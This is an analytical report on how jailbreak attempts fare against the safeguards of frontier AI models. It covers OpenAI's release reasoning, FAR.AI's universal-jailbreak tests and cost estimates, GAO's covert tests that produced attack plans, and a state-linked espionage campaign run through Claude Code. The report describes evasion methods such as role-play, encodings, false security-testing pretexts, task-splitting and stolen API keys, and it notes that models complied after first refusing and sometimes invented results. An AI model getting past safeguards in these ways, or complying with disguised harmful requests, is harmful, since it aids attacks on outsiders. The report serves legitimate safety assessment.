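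The result also depends on the turns being independent. Suppose instead that a universal jailbreak works on every turn in 90% of attacks and on no turn in the other 10%. The average success rate per turn is still 90%, but now 90% of attacks succeed.

| What happens over 50 turns at 90% each | Attacks that finish | Average turns needed to finish | Average blocks on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent turns, attacker gives up at the first block | 0.5% | 50 | 0 |
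| Independent turns, attacker starts again after each block | All, eventually | 1,930 | 193 |
| Independent turns, attacker retries the blocked turn | All, eventually | 56 | 6 |
| Jailbreak works on the whole attack or not at all | 90% | 50 | 0 |

OpenAI's CyberGym results give some support to the argument that small chances of detection add up in long tasks, at least when the attacker can't resume. The safeguards reduced the success rate of OpenAI's best jailbreak from 83% of tasks to 10%, so it still succeeded on about one in eight of the tasks that the model could otherwise have solved. Over 200 independent steps, a 1% chance at each step of a block that ends the attempt would produce roughly the same drop.

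The argument doesn't cover AISI's jailbreaks, which kept working through long tasks without a new jailbreak at each turn and seem not to have made the model less capable. OpenAI acknowledges this gap by concentrating on universal jailbreaks. The argument is a reason to prioritize them, but it is little reassurance when testers keep finding them.

OpenAI has since qualified its position in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its next flagship model. It still prioritises widely reusable attacks but also counts single-task failures that would help with an important step towards severe harm. Its list of threats now includes harmful work split into permissible parts.

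### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI considers it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and it did not require its safeguards to be unbreakable. It aims to make finding such jailbreaks take considerable time and effort. The standard in its internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decided that its safeguards met this standard after its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation.

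The decision relied partly on the model's limits. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and write pieces of an exploit, but it couldn't complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below Critical, the highest level in its framework. The company's worst scenarios are an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit for widely used software and a multibillion-dollar break-in to the banking system. OpenAI judged that the groups likely to attempt these lack skills, equipment and money that the model would not necessarily supply.

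OpenAI also argued that withholding the model would do harm. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security holes than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders more than attackers. Defenders could repair their systems before models became better at attack. OpenAI reserved the most sensitive work for vetted users and planned to keep searching for jailbreaks after launch.

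These reasons are strongest for well-defended targets. But OpenAI also wanted to stop moderately skilled people from attacking poorly defended systems in bulk, and the model's limited capabilities offer much less protection there. GPT-5.5 had already completed one simulated attack on a weakly defended network. OpenAI therefore depends more heavily on its safeguards for such targets. The time AISI needed to break them is hard to reconcile with "considerable time and effort" unless AISI's special access explains most of its speed. OpenAI has not published how many hours would be enough.

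The argument that defenders benefit more than attackers is the better one for release because it doesn't depend on the safeguards being unbreakable. But OpenAI expected this argument to weaken as models improved.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. This removed one of the main reasons for accepting imperfect safeguards on GPT-5.6.

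For Astra, OpenAI concentrated on the model's own resistance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, and half the prompts came from attackers that had also supplied Astra's training data. The other half came from an attacker that had not, so the result is better evidence of general improvement than a test on familiar attacks alone.

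The safeguards chapter of Astra's system card includes no test by AISI. It reports that four private organisations looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behaviour without much loss of ability, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI estimates that one part of the automated search used 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. Because of that exclusion, the figure does not show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

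AISI's July results are still somewhat relevant to current products because OpenAI gave the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added on 22 September, the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The new models themselves are harder to jailbreak. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the same cyber prompts and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%. OpenAI has also had time to repair the outer layers of safeguards, but AISI has published no new test of those layers.

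AISI's safeguards research page, with posts up to 23 November 2026, lists no study of misuse safeguards on Astra or any later OpenAI model. Its September post on Astra concerns attacks that the model carried out in simulation without permission, not users getting past its safeguards. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports on 25 September that AISI would not get access to test the two companies' new models. Those reports came three weeks after Astra's release, so they do little to explain the lack of a safeguard result for it.

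AISI later tested the capabilities of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50. AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. It tested versions without the public models' guardrails against cyberattacks, so the result shows what the model might do after a successful jailbreak but doesn't measure how hard it would be to find one. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI replied that the released model has stricter safeguards and that users need further security screening for wider access.

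## Two outside audits of several companies' models

In 2026 two organisations tested four companies' models through the same channels that customers use, whereas Anthropic ran its own bounties and OpenAI helped AISI test its models. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for models from Google and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), but none for models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, got all four companies' chatbots to help plan a violent attack.

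### FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies using 67 jailbreaking techniques, collected mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are framings that contain the harmful request. The others modify a framing, for example by adding a persona, a false claim of authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together from techniques that tend to work.

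There were 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests asked for technical details with little legitimate use but did not mention a purpose. The other half were less technical and openly harmful.

FAR.AI tested the combinations in stages because trying every one on every request would have taken over two million queries for four models. It first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped any that failed on more than half. It tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests under the same rule, then tried those that passed on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

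A smaller language model graded the answers, and FAR.AI staff checked 600 of its grades by hand. The grader wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, which is below the threshold. The counts for weak models are therefore probably too low. The misses are unlikely to explain the zeros, because the staff found no real successes among 200 randomly chosen responses from earlier Claude and GPT models.

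### Which models broke

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models below in the week of 13 July.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In the red-teamer's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |
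| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The red-teamer had not tailored these combinations to any model, and the combinations worked best in domains where random ones also did well. An expert could therefore exploit the same weaknesses more efficiently, without needing to find new ones.

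Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse, in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, already scored zero.

FAR.AI also sent the requests without any jailbreak, ten times each. None of the four newest models answered an openly harmful request. But Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests, including 7 of the 36 on radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 did so for none. In a separate test, Grok labelled nearly all of these requests as harmful or refused to label them, so a failure to recognise the danger doesn't explain most of its harmful answers.

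In the runs without jailbreaks, FAR.AI also recorded how often the companies blocked a request before the model began to answer. The table averages these rates across technical and openly harmful requests.

| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 1% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
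| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 39% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Early filters at all four companies blocked most biology requests, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of their models. Google and SpaceXAI blocked no plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks at this stage, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both companies' models in both domains. The two companies evidently know how to filter requests but do so in only some domains. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's early filters blocked just 1% of chemistry requests, yet the search found no universal jailbreak for chemistry on GPT-5.6 Sol.

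### Where the dollar figures come from

The cost estimates describe an imaginary attacker who works through FAR.AI's combinations in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise runs it on about 100 requests to confirm that it is universal. In simplified form:

cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works

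If one combination in 16 works, roughly the rate for Grok 4.5, and the eight-request trial gives no false results, an attacker needs 128 requests to try 16 combinations and about 95 more to confirm the one that works, for a total of about 220. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate if the working jailbreaks are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

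The costs depend heavily on the attacker's method. Outside biology, breaking Grok 4.5 would cost $102 to $206 per domain with the short trial, but $719 to $954 for an attacker who skipped it and ran every combination on 100 requests. The ranking is more dependable, since it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

A real attacker would probably pay more than $58. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The formula also has no term for losing an account, which could easily happen to a customer who sends hundreds of requests about nerve agents. Nobody checked whether the instructions were correct, so the attacker might pay for detailed answers that don't work.

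### What a score of zero allows

If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks for a model, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations would still be 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The $14,200 figure, from the same calculation, is roughly what the imaginary attacker would spend on average if three combinations in 1,000 worked. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but it is an average, and at that success rate one attacker in 20 would find a universal jailbreak within the first 17 combinations. The figure is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which is harder to break.

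A more serious limit is that FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, in which a person or program reads the model's refusal, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Timm and colleagues left these out because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat across thousands of combinations. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to fail. AISI's testers adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks for its cyber safeguards, so a result of zero in FAR.AI's test does not mean that no jailbreaks exist.

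*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports tests of both kinds of attack on Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play, succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%). An automated search that kept rewriting its prompts succeeded on 393 of the requests (5%). Franco counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful.

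These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zero because Franco counted single successes, each of which could use a different prompt, and the requests ranged from weapons to misinformation and fraud. Fable 5's failure rate was near zero on requests to write exploits and ransomware, which are closer to FAR.AI's subject. Overall, on the two types of attack that Franco used against both models, its successor, Fable 5.1, gave harmful answers in 8.2% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase, but a good score for one version is still weak evidence of how the next will perform.

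FAR.AI uses its fixed attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with the listed weapons or with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails lacks defences that other developers have published and already use, such as probes on the model's activations and separate filters for requests and answers, though they don't claim that a model that passes is secure. Their argument about failing models is sound for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because anyone with the toolkit could find the jailbreaks cheaply, and the developers could have found them too.

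### GAO's covert tests

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. The companies did not know about the tests at the time, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario in which the user wanted to cause mass casualties with a bomb, and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic damage. GAO published the results on 18 November without disclosing which chatbot had produced which plan.

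Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that both chatbots in the bomb scenario refused at first but later gave the information. In the grid scenario, one chatbot refused to explain how to get the necessary materials, then explained it. Investigators had a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours, and all four plans named specific targets. Both bomb plans used a vehicle, while one grid plan relied on a drone and the other on firearms.

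GAO withheld its prompts and says only that it used common techniques for getting past safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the techniques GAO describes: role-play, encoded requests, a series of small, harmless-looking steps, and harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones. Role-play and disguise both supply a false context in which a forbidden answer appears acceptable. GAO has not disclosed how much each technique contributed to any of the four plans.

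False context is hard to defend against because developers want their models to take context into account. OpenAI told GAO that its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another setting. But users supply most of the context themselves, so the rule works poorly against someone who lies. An earlier GAO briefing, *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), similarly explains that generative AI can't easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

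### How good were the plans?

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander reviewed one set of instructions and confirmed the device would detonate. Other experts told GAO that the attacks on the grid would have an effect.

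GAO called the plans "largely viable", although they contained mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one plan set a date on which the expected event wasn't taking place, and others relied on inaccurate maps or ignored physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb plans contained no hallucinations (invented facts), but the wrong date must have come from one of them, because only they gave exact dates. Walsh may have been referring only to the technical instructions.

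Investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. For safety reasons, GAO did not test every instruction. It has strong evidence, particularly for the bombs, that the chatbots provided useful information, but much weaker evidence that an untrained person could have carried out the attacks.

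The companies detected the misuse late or not at all. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. The two chatbots in the grid scenario later removed some of their answers from the chat history, but a real attacker could have copied them first. GAO couldn't determine whether the removal was a safeguard or an error.

### What the companies replied

Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift, because nobody had tried to make the same plans without a chatbot. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its work. Anthropic's objection is the most important one to the tests. Much of an attack plan, such as the location of a hotel or the date of a conference, is available from an ordinary search. Cybernews reports that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but GAO had no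 comparison group, so its tests can't show how large the uplift was.

Anthropic also argued that GAO could not compare the companies because each chatbot faced only one scenario. GAO accepted this and agreed that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details had come from ChatGPT and which from investigators. According to FedScoop, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and concluded that three, or less than 1%, had fallen short of its policies. Walsh recalled one company saying that, of the responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts, about a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third tried to steer the user towards something safer. He replied that GAO had still got the information it wanted. Both accounts can be accurate, because an attacker doesn't need most of the answers to be harmful.

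OpenAI then sent the same requests to the newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused the prompts that had produced the three bad responses. The company ran this check itself and only replayed old prompts. An investigator would have changed the next message after Astra refused, so the check shows that Astra handles these prompts better but not that the same investigator would have failed.

Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google's safeguards had since improved. SpaceXAI also described improvements throughout its system, including training Grok to refuse requests whose harmful intent is hidden. It added that it adjusts moderation to each account's risk, and that it considered GAO's paid American accounts lower-risk than free or foreign ones. This may be reasonable on average, but someone planning an attack in the United States can easily pay for an American account.

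### Why the verdicts differ

FAR.AI and GAO set different thresholds for failure. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak only if the same combination worked on at least 54 of 72 requests. GAO's investigators needed only enough answers for one plan and could use a different approach to get each answer. A technique that worked on 40% of requests would therefore have been very useful to GAO, though FAR.AI would not have counted it.

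GAO's investigators also held conversations with the models, so they could read a refusal, work out what had caused it and try something else. FAR.AI had excluded this kind of attack, sending only one message and, at most, scripted follow-ups.

The two audits also covered different harms. FAR.AI's five domains include bombs, but not attacks on a substation with firearms or a drone. Companies have put much of their effort into biology. OpenAI, for example, blocked 90% of FAR.AI's plain biology requests before GPT-5.6 Sol began to answer, but only 8% of those about explosives. Attack planning also involves many ordinary questions about places and dates, which a filter for weapons instructions would not be designed to block.

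Newer models are probably not the main explanation for the difference, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also scored zero in FAR.AI's test in the week of 29 June. Improvements between the spring and July may still explain some of it.

Tests by the technology company Cisco help separate the effect of multi-turn conversation from the differences between companies. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Cisco's researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation towards biological weapons. Attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88% across the 15 models.

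Even the most resistant model failed sometimes, which fits GAO's success with all four chatbots. Claude and Gemini also failed on biology, where FAR.AI's random search had found no universal jailbreak for either company's newest model. The elevenfold gap between the best and worst models supports FAR.AI's conclusion that some are much easier to break than others. The most resistant model withstood 92% of the attempts, so The Next Web overstates the results for that model when it treats them as proof that five turns are enough to get past the safeguards. But if each separate attempt had the same 8% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about nine attempts.

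### Moving to the weakest provider

Differences between companies matter because a blocked user can go elsewhere. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later came back for help polishing a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI could not verify everything in the report, but it found matching posts online.

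Some attackers use several models from the start. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it and Anthropic had each caught the same group using their models. These cases show that attackers can switch between models easily, but not that they look for the weakest safeguards, since people also choose models for price, language or abilities.

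Attackers can easily switch between models, and FAR.AI's estimates illustrate how this limits what one company can achieve. An attacker who has the toolkit and will use any of the four models pays $58, the cost of breaking Grok. That price would stay the same if Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break. If SpaceXAI made Grok unbreakable, the price would rise only to $278, the cost of breaking Gemini. Both SpaceXAI and Google would have to improve their safeguards before the price reached thousands of dollars, and even then the attacker could turn to an open-weight model.

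This calculation treats the models as interchangeable. If the best-protected model is also the most capable, an attacker who switches to another gets less help, so its strong safeguards are valuable even when other models have weak ones. Switching also takes time and gives another company a chance to notice the attacker, and some people will give up. Safeguards on one company's models therefore reduce risk, but by less than tests of those models alone would suggest.

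Developers also have a financial reason to protect too little. They pay for the computing that safeguards use and lose customers whose legitimate requests they block, but most victims of an attack would be outsiders. Hypothetically, a safeguard might cost a company $20 million a year and prevent an expected $100 million of harm. If the company would have borne only $5 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the safeguard leaves it $15 million worse off, even though society gains $80 million. The incentive to add safeguards is weaker still when attackers can easily switch models, because a blocked attacker may cause the same harm with a competitor's model.

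GAO's 2025 briefing similarly describes developers' incentives as mainly about improving performance. But that incentive doesn't fully determine what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI spent more than a year building layered safeguards, and Timm and colleagues credit that work for their results. All four companies also filter biology requests heavily, although a biological attack would mostly harm outsiders. Companies may expect particularly severe legal or political consequences if their model contributed to one. They may also find biology cheaper to restrict than cybersecurity, where a filter would block many more paying customers.

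In their replies to GAO, the developers said that they take the risk seriously and keep improving. Anthropic said that it assumes any single protection can fail, so it uses several. Google called building beneficial AI a collective effort and pointed to its policy against dangerous uses, which it expects users to follow. OpenAI said that it continuously tests its systems and fixes the gaps it finds. FAR.AI's results partly support Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims, because the two companies' models withstood every fixed attack. Google's policy does not stop someone who intends to break it, and the case for Google's and SpaceXAI's safeguards depends on improvements made since the tests.

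Publishing results by company could strengthen the incentive, because customers and regulators could see which companies are lagging. FAR.AI hopes its leaderboard will have this effect. But attackers could also use a public ranking to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI and GAO both withhold details of the jailbreaks, but FAR.AI names the companies, while GAO doesn't disclose which company produced which plan. GAO's approach gives attackers less guidance but puts little pressure on any particular company. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and improve its safeguards.

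Legal requirements could set the same minimum for every company. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's tests, is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress. She has promised an early hearing on AI safety and told reporters she would look into requiring more rigorous testing.

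## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write and run software with little supervision. A group was using the tool to break into companies and government agencies. The group wanted real data, unlike the testers in bounties and audits, and Claude's safeguards had not prevented the attacks from starting.

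Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It has high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002 ("generative threat group" is its label for people it catches abusing AI).

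### How people and Claude divided the work

The operators built a program that tracked each attack and assigned tasks to several copies of Claude. Claude mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators stepped in when an attack was about to escalate.

| Stage | Claude's part | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
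| Reconnaissance | Mapping systems and finding weaknesses | Whether to begin the break-in |
| Spreading through the network | Collecting and testing passwords | Whether to use them, and on which sensitive systems |
| Theft | Searching and sorting data | What to take |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In the post announcing the report, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

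The percentage depends on whether building the framework counts as part of the campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. Suppose building it took 400 hours, and attacking each of 30 targets took 20 hours of Claude's time and 2 hours of a person's. People would have done 9% of the work of running the attacks but 43% of the work on the whole project.

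Klein also estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people. This is a more useful measure of uplift than the percentage, but it is Anthropic's own guess, and nobody ran a comparison to test it.

### Why the safeguards did not stop it at once

The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. The story was plausible because security firms do break into clients' networks by agreement, often with the same tools attackers use, and Claude couldn't check whether a client had agreed. GAO's investigators similarly used false context in their covert tests.

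The framework also split each attack into small tasks, such as listing the services on a network or checking whether a password works, which system administrators do routinely. According to Anthropic, Claude carried out these tasks without access to the malicious plan that connected them.

This explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic also says that Claude kept its working context across sessions spanning several days and wrote a full record of each attack. At least some copies of Claude therefore saw much more than one routine task. In one intrusion, Claude created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, which is hard to mistake for ordinary administration. By then, the false claim that this was security testing probably mattered more than splitting the attack into small tasks. Anthropic has not published the prompts or said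 how often Claude refused, so outsiders can't tell how much each trick contributed.

Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that the group had also used sophisticated network infrastructure to get around safeguards and detection, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were already in use, but they did not screen for computer break-ins.

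### How monitoring caught the group

Anthropic says the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but does not describe the trigger. Its investigators concluded from the accounts' usage that Claude was working largely on its own. At the busiest times, the accounts made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could do by hand. (Anthropic first reported the peak as thousands per second and corrected it a day later.) Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, because it was reading stolen files instead of writing explanations for someone.

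Account-level monitoring can detect such patterns, but none of them proves an attack. A customer using Claude Code on a large software project also sends rapid requests and far more text than they receive. A monitor that flagged speed alone would mostly catch programmers, so it also has to check what the requests are for.

During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group went unnoticed. The bans could not remove intruders from networks the group had already broken into, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams.

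Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and widened the range of patterns it monitors for. It also began prototyping early-warning systems for autonomous attacks and developing new ways to investigate large, distributed operations. Its report included no measurements of how well any of this worked.

Claude's errors also limited the operation. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its claims before acting on them, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But such errors are a poor safeguard, because an attacker loses only the time needed to check a false result, and developers are trying to make their models more accurate for everyone.

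### What the critics doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. A security specialist known as djnn objected that outsiders could verify very little of the report, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. This helps the recipients defend themselves, but without public indicators or the names of victims, the public still has to take Anthropic's word for most of the story.

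Other critics doubted how much Claude had done. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users struggle to get it. However, Anthropic's figure is Claude's share of the work, not how often it complied or succeeded. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but raised the better objection that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done just as well.

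Part of this dispute is about wording. Anthropic announced a large attack "executed without substantial human intervention", while Klein told CyberScoop that it was not fully automatic. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the phrase "partially autonomous". At the hearing that followed, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former security chief, said the techniques may not have been new but the automation was a meaningful shift (U.S. House of Representatives transcript, 2025). His reading fits the evidence best. Anthropic itself says the tools were ordinary, but automation would still matter if it let one operator do the work of ten.

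The attribution to China rests largely on evidence Anthropic has kept private. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and targets that matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, though an impostor could easily copy that schedule. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and suggested that the group may have wanted to be seen.

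Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Both companies had commercial interests in the dispute, since Meta released open-weight models that competed with Anthropic's. The case is also weak evidence for restricting such models, because the attackers used a closed one. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the case entirely, since publishing it meant admitting that its safeguards had failed. But the company had a reason to exaggerate Claude's abilities, because reporting that Claude could do the work of a team of hackers also advertised the model.

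### What threat reports can count

A company's threat report can show that a method of abuse has worked against safeguards in real use, and what the abuse looked like to the company. But the report includes only the cases the company noticed, so it can't show how common the abuse is.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a year of malicious cyber activity on Claude, from March 2025 to March 2026, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. That count doesn't show how many such accounts existed. The total would be 1,664 if Anthropic caught half of them and 8,320 if it caught a tenth. If the count doubled the following year, the cause could be more abuse or better detection.

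Estimating how much abuse a company misses requires a source independent of its own monitoring. Suppose investigators working from victims' networks traced attacks to 20 Claude accounts, and Anthropic had already banned 5 of them. Its monitoring would then appear to catch about a quarter of abusive accounts, so the total would be about four times as many as it caught, or roughly 3,300. The true total would be higher if both methods tended to catch the same careless attackers.

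Investigators can sometimes recognise an attacker's use of AI from the victim's side. In an October 2025 report described by The Stack, the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group it believed to be linked to China was using language models. Volexity based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions, and it published indicators that others could check. Its findings support the general trend, but not Anthropic's specific claims about GTG-1002.

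### The 2026 reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The September report includes indicators of compromise for several groups, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint.

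One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. It had Claude search for unknown flaws in network and security products and test attacks on laboratory copies until the attacks worked. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Such testing reduces the problem GTG-1002 had with invented results, because a false claim fails in the laboratory before anyone relies on it.

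Several attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to Claude. A French-speaking activist ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys undermine account-level monitoring, which relies on an account's history, because that history belongs to a legitimate customer. Banning the account would also cut off that customer.

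Only one of these cases involved misuse of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and it was a case of illicit copying. Anthropic points to Mythos's safeguards, which greatly reduce the model's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but Anthropic could also have found little misuse because fewer attackers had access to the models or because its monitoring missed the attackers who did.

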